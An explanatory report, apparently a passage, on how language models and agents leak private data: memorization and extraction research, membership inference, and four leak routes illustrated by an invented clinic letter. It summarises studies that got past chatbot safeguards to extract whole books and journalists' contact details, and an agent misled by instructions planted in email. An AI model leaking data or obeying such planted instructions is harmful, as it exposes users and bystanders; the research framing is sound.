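# Quiet data leakage through deployed language models and agents

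## What is a quiet leak, and who could notice one?

A quiet leak is a disclosure of private or confidential data that the person or organisation it belongs to does not notice at the time. Such leaks happened before computers existed, for example when an office worker gossiped about a sealed file. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added new ways for them to happen. A model can reproduce private text from the data its developer trained it on. Employees paste confidential documents into chatbots, and the companies that run the chatbots sometimes fail to keep that data secure. A model that can read mail and send messages can pass a document to an outsider, by mistake or because the outsider tricked it. These leaks can happen without any malfunction, and the person with the most to lose may never have used a chatbot.

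### Parameters and context

A language model takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece, using a very large set of numbers called parameters. The developer sets these numbers by training the model. During training, a program runs through an enormous body of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model's predictions come closer to the actual text. Much of the training data comes from the public web. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen collections. After that, the parameters stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

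The prompt is the text, files and other material that a person sends to the model to work on. The context is everything the model can read while producing one answer, including the prompt, any documents that a search system has fetched, and the results of any tools. The original GPT-4's context could hold 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and GPT-4.1's could hold a million, according to Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*. A million tokens is enough for a long run of somebody's correspondence.

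Most people don't run a model themselves but send their prompts to a provider, the company that runs it. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read mail, open web pages or run code. It works in a loop in which the model writes a request for a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent's context therefore comes to include text that its user neither chose nor read, and its output can be an action, such as sending an email.

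Private data can leak from a model's parameters or from its context, in different ways. A letter in the context, for example, stays there word for word for the length of a task. It can reach anyone who sees the answer, anyone who can open the provider's stored copy of the prompt, and any address the agent can write to. Someone could keep a log of what passes through each of these routes.

When a model trains on a letter, the letter's influence spreads over parameters that the model also uses for all other text, so there is no separate file for an engineer to open or delete. Usually nobody could recover the letter, but sometimes a model memorizes particular training text, which means it stores the text in its parameters and can reproduce it. Researchers have measured how often this happens. If a model has memorized a letter, every copy of the model contains it and can output it to a stranger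 years later, with nothing to distinguish it from text the model made up. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) separates memorization from inference, in which a model works out a fact about someone, such as where they live, from clues in other text.

Data from prompts can also end up in later training data. Mireshghallah and Li read the providers' policies in September 2025 and found that all the major providers collected consumers' data by default and left it to users to opt out.

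### Traces, signals and the people who might see them

A trace is any record that a leak leaves behind, whether or not anyone reads it. A signal is a trace that reaches someone able to recognise the leak from it. For example, a line in a server log showing that a file went to an unfamiliar web address is a trace. It becomes a signal if an engineer reads it and knows both that the file held medical letters and that the address was not authorised to receive them. An engineer who knows only one of those facts will probably miss the leak.

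A leak is quiet if the victim, the person or organisation whose data it discloses, does not notice it at the time. A provider's security staff may have an unmistakable signal within the hour, but the leak stays quiet until somebody tells the victim.

The victim of a leak is often someone other than the user. Sella-Villa (2026), writing about European Union law, describes a "third-party privacy problem", in which technologies collect data about people who neither use a service nor take part in it. The paper opens with a robotaxi that identifies and tracks a pedestrian on a street corner. Sella-Villa argues that most privacy laws are based on a one-to-one relationship, which fails to capture all the interests of such bystanders. Prompts also contain information about bystanders, since people ask chatbots about their patients, tenants and former partners. Bystanders who never opened an account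 have no chat history to check and no provider to contact.

Users are closer to the event, but they see only the answer and, after an agent's task, perhaps a short report of what it did. They often don't object even when the system has failed them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 exchanges from WildChat, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the 2024-era answers with answers from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained still drew no overt sign from the user. These failures were mostly unmet needs, not leaks, and some users surely noticed a bad answer and said nothing. Unlike a user who gets a bad answer, though, a user whose prompt exposes somebody else may have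 no reason to complain.

The user's employer can see what passes through its own network and devices. It may run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing data and flags or blocks anything that looks sensitive. The employer sees little of what an employee types on a personal phone.

The provider usually has the fullest record, including prompts, answers and tool requests, but it has no list of which names in which documents are secret. Ordinary monitoring doesn't help much either. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that the rules requiring financial firms to prepare for technology failures focus on service outages, whereas an AI system can be wrong all day while remaining available. A chatbot that is leaking data is still available, and its answers may even be right. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly describes AI safety work as well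 prepared to notice a shocking output but poorly prepared for faults hidden in ordinary work.

The recipient has the leaked data. An honest person who receives a misdirected email may write back, but a thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a chatbot user who sees a stranger's address may assume that the model made it up. Outside researchers also look for leaks, though finding exposed data does not tell them who accessed it earlier. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found an openly accessible database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with chat histories among more than a million lines of logs.

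### One letter, four routes

Whether the victim can learn of a leak depends on whether anyone records it, who holds the record, whether anyone looks at it, and whether anyone tells the victim. The order matters because a record has to exist before anyone can look at it, and its holder has to look at it before they can tell the victim.

In an invented case, a patient who does not use chatbots writes to a clinic about a diagnosis and signs with a full name and address.

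In the first version, the clinic's website accidentally exposes the letter. A program that gathers web pages copies it, the copy ends up in a model's training data, and the model memorizes it. Two years later, a stranger asks the model a question, and it answers with a few lines of the letter, including the patient's name. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the provider may have a log of that conversation, and the developer may still have the training data. If the stranger runs a downloaded copy of the model, there may be no log at all. Nobody has a reason to compare the answer with the letter, and the stranger may not realise that the patient is a real person, so no one discovers the leak or tells the patient.

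Now suppose that the website was secure, but a clerk at the clinic pasted the letter into a chatbot to get a summary. Sending it discloses the letter to the chatbot's provider, which the patient never agreed to. The clerk's chat history and the provider's systems keep records of this, as perhaps does the clinic's DLP software if the clerk used a work computer. The DLP software might also raise an alert. The provider's automatic checks mainly target forbidden uses, and summarising a letter is not one. The clerk was trying to save time and sees nothing to report. The patient learns of the disclosure only if the clinic discovers it and decides to tell them.

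The third version starts from the same prompt, which the provider has stored. An intruder copies the database of stored prompts, or an employee leaves it open to the internet. The provider may have access logs, and in this case somebody is fairly likely to look, because companies employ people to watch for intruders and outside researchers search for open databases. Telling the patient is harder. The provider knows the clerk's account and can write to the clerk or the clinic. Someone there must then work out what the clerk pasted months ago, find the patient's name in it, and warn the patient.

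Last, the clinic gives an agent access to its mailbox. The agent attaches the letter to a message for the wrong person, or it follows instructions that an outsider planted in an incoming email. This leaves records in the sent-mail folder, the agent's log of its actions, the provider's copy of the context, and the recipient's inbox. The clinic could check the first two at any time, but it took on the agent so that staff would not have to read all that mail, and nothing prompts them to look when a task ends normally. The patient's best chance of learning about the leak is that an honest recipient reports it.

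### Where research has looked

Mireshghallah and Li argue that research on the privacy of language models has focused on the first of these versions and neglected more pressing ones. They sort incidents into five kinds, according to whose data gets out, who sees it and what part the model plays. They collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security, and assigned each paper to one kind.

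| Kind of incident | Part the model plays | Victim | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | Data store | Users, and bystanders with public data | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage, through a provider's policies or a breach | Not directly involved | User | 43.6% |
| Indirect leakage of chats and context | Autonomous agent | User | 2.0% |
| Inference of personal attributes | Inference engine | Bystander | 5.8% |
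| Aggregation of public facts about a person | Search engine | Bystander with public data | 0.2% |

The letter in the training data belongs in the first row, the clerk's prompt and the provider's breach in the second, and the agent's email in the third. In the last two rows, the model guesses a fact or gathers it from scattered public pages, so no confidential document has to get out. Mireshghallah and Li list only the user as a victim in the second and third rows, which is too narrow because the patient was not a user in any version of the story.

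The counts support a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests. Mireshghallah and Li report that 92% of the papers fall into the first two rows, but at most about half of those are about memorization. The second row is mostly work on keeping prompts and training data off central servers, for example by computing on encrypted text. Even the first row includes related topics, such as the theft of whole models. The decade also began years before there were language-model agents to study, which must partly explain the 2.0% figure. The sorting looks sound, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which did it, agreed with a human check on 96% of a sample of 50 papers.

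Mireshghallah and Li attribute this to the large research communities that have grown up around particular techniques. Mireshghallah also told Help Net Security, in *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way*, that AI researchers rarely engage with work from neighbouring fields and have little institutional incentive to do so.

Mireshghallah and Li also argue that the danger of word-for-word recall of web training data is overstated, that fine-tuning on small private collections is a real danger, and that the worst damage comes from data collection, breaches and agents. Much of their evidence for the last claim is a list of leaks that somebody noticed, such as the DeepSeek database. A breach makes the news when a security firm finds it, but a few lines of a patient's letter in a stranger's chat would probably never be recorded as an incident. A shortage of such cases in the press is therefore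 weak evidence that they are rare.

### Why noticing matters

Most remedies for harm begin with someone who knows about it, so a quiet leak doesn't trigger them. Engineers repair the faults that people report to them. A court can award damages only to a claimant who has discovered the injury and can identify who caused it. Lawmakers tend to correct a rule after enough cases have come to light.

This bears on a wider dispute over how to govern AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for resilience, which they define, following two earlier scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They argue that restrictions in advance suit AI poorly because risks are hard to establish before a technology is in use. They would rather prepare to limit damage, with early warning systems, duties to report adverse events and protection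 for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that this approach could fail, because blame is easy to assign after a transport accident but very hard to assign for the harms of social media, and because the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, draws on news reports and so shares their biases. Quiet leaks are closer to the social media case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

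Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. They are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who disagreed with them, arguing that some of AI's risks are unknown even to its developers and that this justifies extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson's examples are cyberattacks and biological threats. The difficulty with leaks is demonstrating the harm, so an older argument fits them better. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four factors that should decide between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it. One was the chance that those responsible would never be sued. A company that doesn't expect to be sued has less reason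 to pay for precautions, while a safety rule does not depend on the victim coming forward.

Even when people discover a privacy violation, they often get no remedy, as Citron and Solove (2022) showed, because courts struggle with harms that are small and spread over many people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove (2025) warns that regulators who review a system after its release may be too late to stop the harm, while those who review it beforehand may slow innovation. The reporting duties that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would help when a company sees signs of a leak and would prefer to say nothing, but not when the company hasn't noticed the leak either, which is where the argument for prevention is strongest.

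## How much training data can be recovered from a model?

Nobody can recover most of a language model's training data word for word, but models do reproduce a small share of it, including nearly the whole text of a few famous books. Unlike a bestseller, the patient's letter in the clinic example is short, may exist online in a single copy, and has never been quoted. How far the research applies to such a letter depends on what makes a model memorize text.

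Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorized. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a property of the model and extraction as a possible consequence, so a model can have memorized a passage that nobody ever manages to extract.

### Why models memorize

Training improves a model's predictions, and general patterns are enough to predict most text. A model that has learned grammar and the conventions of letter writing can predict much of a letter's opening, but no general pattern predicts the phone number at the bottom. Training can improve that prediction only by tying the number to the words before it. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorization in medical models, notes that a model would theoretically score best on its training data by memorizing the next token after every passage. In practice, the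 datasets are too large for most of this memorization to happen.

Each additional copy of a passage repeats the same adjustment. Duan, Khona and colleagues found in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (2025) that memorization rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. The rule has exceptions. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) includes passages that a model with 6 billion parameters failed to reproduce exactly even though they appeared thousands of times in the training data, but often the output differed only in unimportant characters.

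Larger models memorize more. The same paper gives examples that only the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized, while smaller models continued them with text that fit the theme but had the wrong content. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports about 77,000 memorized 50-token sequences in a model with 304 million parameters and about 176,000 in one with 2.8 billion.

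Duan and colleagues found that models need fewer copies of a simple passage than of a complex one to memorize it. They measured complexity by how far a compression program could shrink the passage. A random account number should therefore take more repetition to memorize than a run of consecutive numbers. But if a model does output that account number, it almost certainly came from the training data, because it is very unlikely to appear by chance.

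### Canaries and exposure

Some of the first careful measurements used training canaries, made-up secrets that researchers put in the training data so they know what to look for afterwards. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a Social Security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the news articles, but it completed the number when given the first few digits.

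Whether a model completes a secret is a crude measure, since it may strongly favour the secret without quite producing it. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the planted secret with all the secrets they could have planted instead. Suppose the secret is a random nine-digit number in a fixed sentence. There are a billion possible numbers. The researchers work out how probable the model finds each version of the sentence and sort the versions from most to least probable. The true secret's place in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

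exposure = log₂(number of candidate secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the true number ranks first, its exposure is log₂ of a billion, or about 29.9 bits, because log₂ 1 is 0. A rank of 1,000 gives about 19.9 bits. If the model was not trained on the number, the rank is random and the exposure is typically about 1 bit.

In one of the experiments, the planted nine-digit number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But according to the published figures, the probability of the whole sentence was only about one in 25,000. Exposure measures how clearly a secret has affected the parameters, not how likely a user is to see it.

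Carlini and colleagues also found that memorization began early in training, long before the models reached their best performance, so it was not caused by training for too long. Simple precautions such as stopping early did not prevent it. One class of privacy-preserving training methods did, but it reduced the models' quality somewhat. The team then extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Because the emails were real correspondence, this is one of the few experiments on the kind of data that people worry about.

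### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and other colleagues looked for memorized text in GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages, without planting any themselves. They generated a large amount of text with the model and used statistical comparisons to pick out passages it had probably memorized. They found software licences and code, but also phone numbers and other personal information. A survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, puts the recovered text at 0.00001% of the training data, or one part in ten million. This is a lower bound on how much can be recovered, because it counts only what one team found with one method.

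Nasr and colleagues worked on a larger scale in 2023. They gave open models short random snippets of Wikipedia and counted the outputs that shared at least 50 tokens in a row with the training data. Satvaty and colleagues report that between 0.1% and 1% of outputs did. Nasr's team also tested ChatGPT, which its developer had trained further to behave as an assistant. They got an early version to output training data word for word by breaking it out of its usual behaviour, so the further training had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

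### The fifty-token test

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test that most researchers and developers now use. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50. The text counts as memorized only if the model outputs the next 50 exactly.

In its usual form the test gives each passage a single try, with the model choosing the most probable token at every step. Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

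1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a probability of p = 0.001 of producing a passage on each try, the chance of recovering it at least once is about 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after about 3,000. Someone who keeps trying may therefore recover a passage that did not appear on the first try.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When a 13-billion-parameter Llama model received the start of one passage, it had a 14.3% chance of continuing it exactly. The standard test would have recorded a failure, because choosing the most probable token at each step led to slightly different wording. When just three close versions of the passage were counted, including the exact one, the chance rose to at least 35.8%.

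Their main finding is that exact matching misses much of the text that can be extracted. They counted a Wikipedia passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.001 probability of producing it. By that standard, 1.42% of the passages were extractable word for word from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, and 2.57% were extractable if a few tokens could differ. Some passages had no chance of being reproduced word for word but a better than 85% chance of being reproduced almost word for word.

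For private data, the looser count is usually the right one, because a sentence with a changed comma can still disclose a diagnosis. Numbers are an exception, since a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the patient and may reach a stranger.

### When a match proves nothing

A model can also produce a passage of training text without having memorized it. Many sentences have only one likely ending, and a good model will predict it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by running every test again on similar text that the model can't have seen. If the model reproduces the new text just as often, its success with the training text is not evidence of memorization.

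A prompt can make a model output text that the model has not memorized. In the simplest case, the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, which works equally well on old and new text. A less obvious case involves a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a target sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorization. Cooper's team used it to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2. They then used it to get a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have memorized because the Finals took place long after its training ended.

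To measure how much apparent memorization is just general predictive ability, researchers tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, but the newer passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent memorization reflected only the model's general ability to predict text. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, it reproduced them for 37 of the training passages (0.74%). It also did so for one of the newer passages, but inspection showed that the text of that passage was not new.

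This is a problem for personal data, much of which is short. If a model completes a sentence about a named person with a common illness or a large city, it may have guessed. But length is only a rough guide, because the chance of a correct guess depends on how predictable the text is. A ten-digit phone number takes up few tokens, but a model is very unlikely to guess the right one.

The same comparison can also reveal memorization that ordinary tests miss. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books from its training data, pairing each with a later book by the same author. They removed the later book's quotations of older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel. They used the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining 50-token stretch as a threshold, and counted anything in the older book that scored higher as memorized.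 By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Most of that text would never come out. The thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷, and even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 tries, the extractable part of *The Da Vinci Code* fell to 12.3% word for word, or 18.7% allowing small differences. Cooper's team therefore proposes calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison and comes out within a realistic number of tries. A letter could pass the comparison, and so count as being in the model's parameters, but still be out of reach of anyone who can only send prompts.

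### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial providers add safeguards against reproducing protected text, so results from open models don't carry over directly to commercial ones. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. In some cases they first had to get past the safeguards.

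Claude 3.7 Sonnet output 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so they are not a ranking of the models by risk. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most experiments recovered 10% or less, though Claude output two of the books almost whole.

These books are close to a worst case because the team chose mostly titles that earlier work had found to be heavily memorized, and popular novels appear online in many copies and quotations. For private data, the experiment still shows that a chatbot's safeguards don't remove memorized text from its parameters, and that a long document can be extracted nearly complete once a model has memorized enough of it.

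### What comes out when nobody is trying

In all the book experiments, the person prompting the model already has part of the text. A stranger able to type the first 50 tokens of the patient's letter would already know something about it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much training text models produce without being given part of it first. They tested three open models and searched each model's entire training corpus for matches.

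When the prompt was the beginning of a training document, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were complete matches of at least 50 tokens. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence that did not appear in the training data, 3 or fewer were. The longest stretch that an output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens for the first kind of prompt and 13 to 18 for the second.

In three of the four pairings of model and corpus, the models reproduced at least roughly as much training text when given no prompt or one common word as when given the real beginnings of training texts. Most of this was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. Barmina and colleagues point out that their prompts are not a sample of what real users type. Still, the results suggest that a stranger is much more likely to come across boilerplate than somebody's letter by accident. This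 may be less true of a user who already knows the patient's name and some details, since their question may be closer to the letter's wording.

### Text that appears only once

A private document usually has few copies, so the most relevant experiments concern text that appears only once in training. Duan and colleagues studied complex passages that appeared once in the training of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two open models whose developers saved many intermediate versions during training. They gave each version 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the passage's next 64 tokens.

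The vast majority of the passages were not memorized at any point in training that the researchers compared. A few were, and these tended to stay memorized as training went on. A later version of the model could also continue some passages that an earlier version could not, although the model had not seen them again in between. The researchers could recover such passages from the earlier version by making small random changes to its parameters. Drawing 200 answers from the unchanged model at each of four randomness settings did not recover them.

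Recovering a hidden passage this way requires altering the model's parameters, which a person can do with a downloaded open model but not by sending prompts to a chatbot. Further training also alters the parameters, so a developer who tests a model and finds nothing can't rely on that result after training it further.

There is reason to doubt that these passages appeared only once in training. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which sequences were inserted a single time into the training of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Even when memorization peaked, the largest model had memorized only about 12 tokens of a sequence on average. The paper also reports that many apparent cases of memorization after one exposure had other explanations. Some passages had near copies that a simple search missed, and others followed patterns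 that the model could already complete before it was trained on those passages.

Duan's published examples look like the first kind. One is an automated message from a chat room for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and another is a blog's disclaimer. Both types of text circulate in many slightly different versions. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis without passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but passages with shorter overlaps would have survived that filter. The evidence that a model can memorize a long, unique document from one exposure is therefore weak. Short details are less safe, because many phone numbers would fit within 12 tokens.

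### Many partly similar texts

Near copies in training data contribute more to memorization than researchers used to think. Developers routinely remove exact duplicates, partly to limit memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether that is enough. They made up 100-token test passages, called canaries, and produced altered versions of each, then trained four existing models further on both. They then ran membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data, and compared the results with those for exact repetitions. This let them express the effect of each altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

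| Change to the copy | Worth, as a fraction of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 10% of token pairs put in the opposite order | About 0.53 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore increase memorization more than one exact copy does. Paraphrases have a smaller effect, which seems to come mainly from the words they share with the original. The models were small, with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues say that larger ones trained from scratch might respond more to meaning.

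They then searched SlimPajama, a public training dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. For sequences that still occurred 1,000 times, they estimated about 4,000 further variants within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens, a common precaution, would still have left about 2,500 variants within 20 edits. These figures describe text that was already very common, and the researchers did not expect a randomly chosen passage to have nearly as many variants.

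The finding also bears on a dispute about what extraction proves. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes models retrained without sequences that the originals had memorized. When the filter removed only exact 50-token copies, the new models still completed between 40% and 48% of the sequences. This seems to show that a model can output a passage it never saw. Cooper and colleagues object that near copies remained in the data, so the model had in effect seen the text. The filtering results support their objection, because the completion rate fell below 2% when the filter also removed any training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence.

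Deleting a document's exact duplicates may therefore not be enough to protect private data. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of colleagues on a confidential project. One asks a chatbot to improve an email, another to rewrite some slides and a third to draft talking points. If the provider later trains on those chats, the prompts will pass the usual filters because they are different enough, even though all of them contain parts of the same secret.

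Repetition makes the details that the copies share easier to recover. A project's code name would appear in every prompt, so each prompt would reinforce it. A thousand letters from one clinic might teach a model the clinic's standard wording without making it more likely to memorize a patient's diagnosis that appears in only one of them.

### Fine-tuning on private records

Fine-tuning data is often more sensitive than web text, because organisations use their own records to adapt a model to their work. The datasets are also small, and training may go over them several times. Mireshghallah and Li considered memorization of this data a more serious danger than memorization of web pages. Savine fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on reports of drug side effects by training a limited number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Adding more parameters increased memorization, though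 with diminishing effect.

The form of the training examples may matter even more. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models to turn rough emails into formal ones that each ended with a four-digit code. When the rough email also contained the code, the model could copy it, and the researchers found almost no memorization even after many repetitions. When the researchers blanked it out of the rough email, the model had to produce the code from the surrounding details, and a few repetitions could be enough for it to memorize the code.

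Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a model to summarise letters. The patient's name is in both the letter and the summary, so these results suggest that memorizing it would help the model little, and the records could be fairly safe. If the clinic instead trains the model to answer questions about patients without showing it their files, every correct answer has to come from the parameters, and the same records could be exposed.

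Canaries turned out to be less reliable than they look. In one experiment, codes that appeared twice showed clear signs of memorization when other codes in the same data appeared up to 64 times. When every code appeared twice, the signs disappeared. Codes that came late in training could also show stronger signs of memorization than codes that had appeared far more often but earlier. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low risk in one test is not enough evidence of low risk in another. A company that plants a few canaries in its customer records and fails to recover them may therefore have learned little about the risk to the real records.

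### The missing figures for private records

Almost all of these measurements use Wikipedia, well-known books, public web collections or made-up secrets. Researchers need to know what was in the training data before they can say that a model reproduced it. Most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, and Barmina and colleagues had to exclude even most models with public parameters for the same reason. Testing for leaks of private records also means handling those records, and publishing a convincing example could expose someone.

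The comparison with unseen text is also harder to make. Researchers can use newer articles for Wikipedia and the author's next book for a novel, but for a medical letter they would need similar letters known to be absent from the training data. Failing to extract the letter would not show that the model hasn't memorized it, since other prompts might bring it out.

Extraction rates for public books probably overstate the risk to an ordinary letter that appeared online once, because the books have been copied and quoted many times. Rates for Wikipedia could understate the risk to a customer record that a company used repeatedly in fine-tuning. The Enron experiment showed that real card numbers can come out of a model trained on real email, but that model was far smaller than today's, and the experiment gives no rate for current models. No published figure gives the chance that an ordinary user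 of a current commercial model will see a particular person's letter from its training data.

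## Would anyone know that a model had revealed their data?

If a chatbot gives a stranger a few lines of the patient's letter, the provider's log probably contains the answer, but nothing in the log shows whose data it is. To find the leak, the provider would have to search the training data for text that matches the answer, then work out that the match is a private letter and not, say, a software licence.

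The stranger can't easily check either. The law professor Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that it is hard to tell invented data from memorized data without full access to the training data.

The patient could look for the leak by asking the chatbot about themselves, but neither a correct answer nor a refusal would prove much. Asking would also reveal the patient's name, and perhaps their diagnosis, to the provider.

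### Why song lyrics are easier to trace

Copyright owners are better placed to notice, because they have the original and a financial reason to look for copies. Lemley and Cooper report more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. In Germany, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, OpenAI's models produced the lyrics in response to very simple questions that named the song. The court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had used them in training.

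In November 2025, the court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to the law firm CMS. This was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal. Lemley and Cooper were still citing it in July 2026.

GEMA knew which songs to ask for and could compare each answer with the published lyrics. OpenAI also agreed that the lyrics were in its training data, which spared GEMA the hardest part of the proof. The patient's letter has no title to ask for, and the patient doesn't know which developer, if any, trained on it. The patient would first have to persuade a developer to search for a letter that the developer may not know it has.

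### Two reports from 2023

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned employees not to give the chatbot confidential information. The lawyer said they had already seen answers that closely matched existing material. Someone who knew the original material had noticed the likeness, but most victims would not be able to do so.

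The report did not establish why ChatGPT's answers resembled Amazon's material. Employees' own prompts are an unlikely source, since OpenAI had trained the underlying model before the public could use ChatGPT. The model could have learned from the extensive technical material Amazon publishes on the web, or given a standard answer to a standard question without having seen the company's version. To settle the matter, Amazon would have needed something like the comparison with unseen text that Cooper and colleagues later proposed.

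In December 2023, the New York Times journalist Jeremy White described receiving an email from Rui Zhu, a researcher at Indiana University, who had obtained White's address from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhu's team had got past the model's usual refusals and extracted contact details for more than 30 Times employees. Many of the personal addresses were wrong, but 80% of the work addresses were right.

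This showed that a commercial model could give out real people's contact details, because those people could check them. It did not show that the model had memorized every correct address. Work addresses at one company usually follow a pattern, so a model may be able to construct a journalist's address from their name and employer. The finding also left open whether anyone else had obtained the addresses earlier. White found out because a researcher wrote, and someone with worse intentions would not have.

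### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A person who suspects that a model trained on their text could try membership inference. In the simplest version, the tester measures how probable the model finds the text, since training raises the probability of the texts it uses. Stronger versions correct for the text's general predictability with a reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on the text:

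score = average log-probability under the tested model − average log-probability under the reference model

The tester concludes that the text was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the texts that were in the data (members) but also flags more that were not (non-members). Researchers therefore often report the share of members that a test catches when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. They also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

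In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave the membership inference test far more help than an outsider could, by training over 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over a suitably large dataset. For many texts, the result was close to arbitrary and could change if the same training data came in a different order.

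They also found that a positive result is a poor guide to whether a model will reveal a text. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to have been in the training data, 713 had been. Yet even the easiest of these to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A patient with a positive result would know that the letter had probably been in the training data, but not whether a stranger was likely to see it.

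Newer tests have not done much better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on the OLMo 2 models, after matching texts from the training data with texts outside it for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted AUCs by up to 0.42, so a test can look impressive merely because the groups differ in style or age.

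### What a positive result is worth

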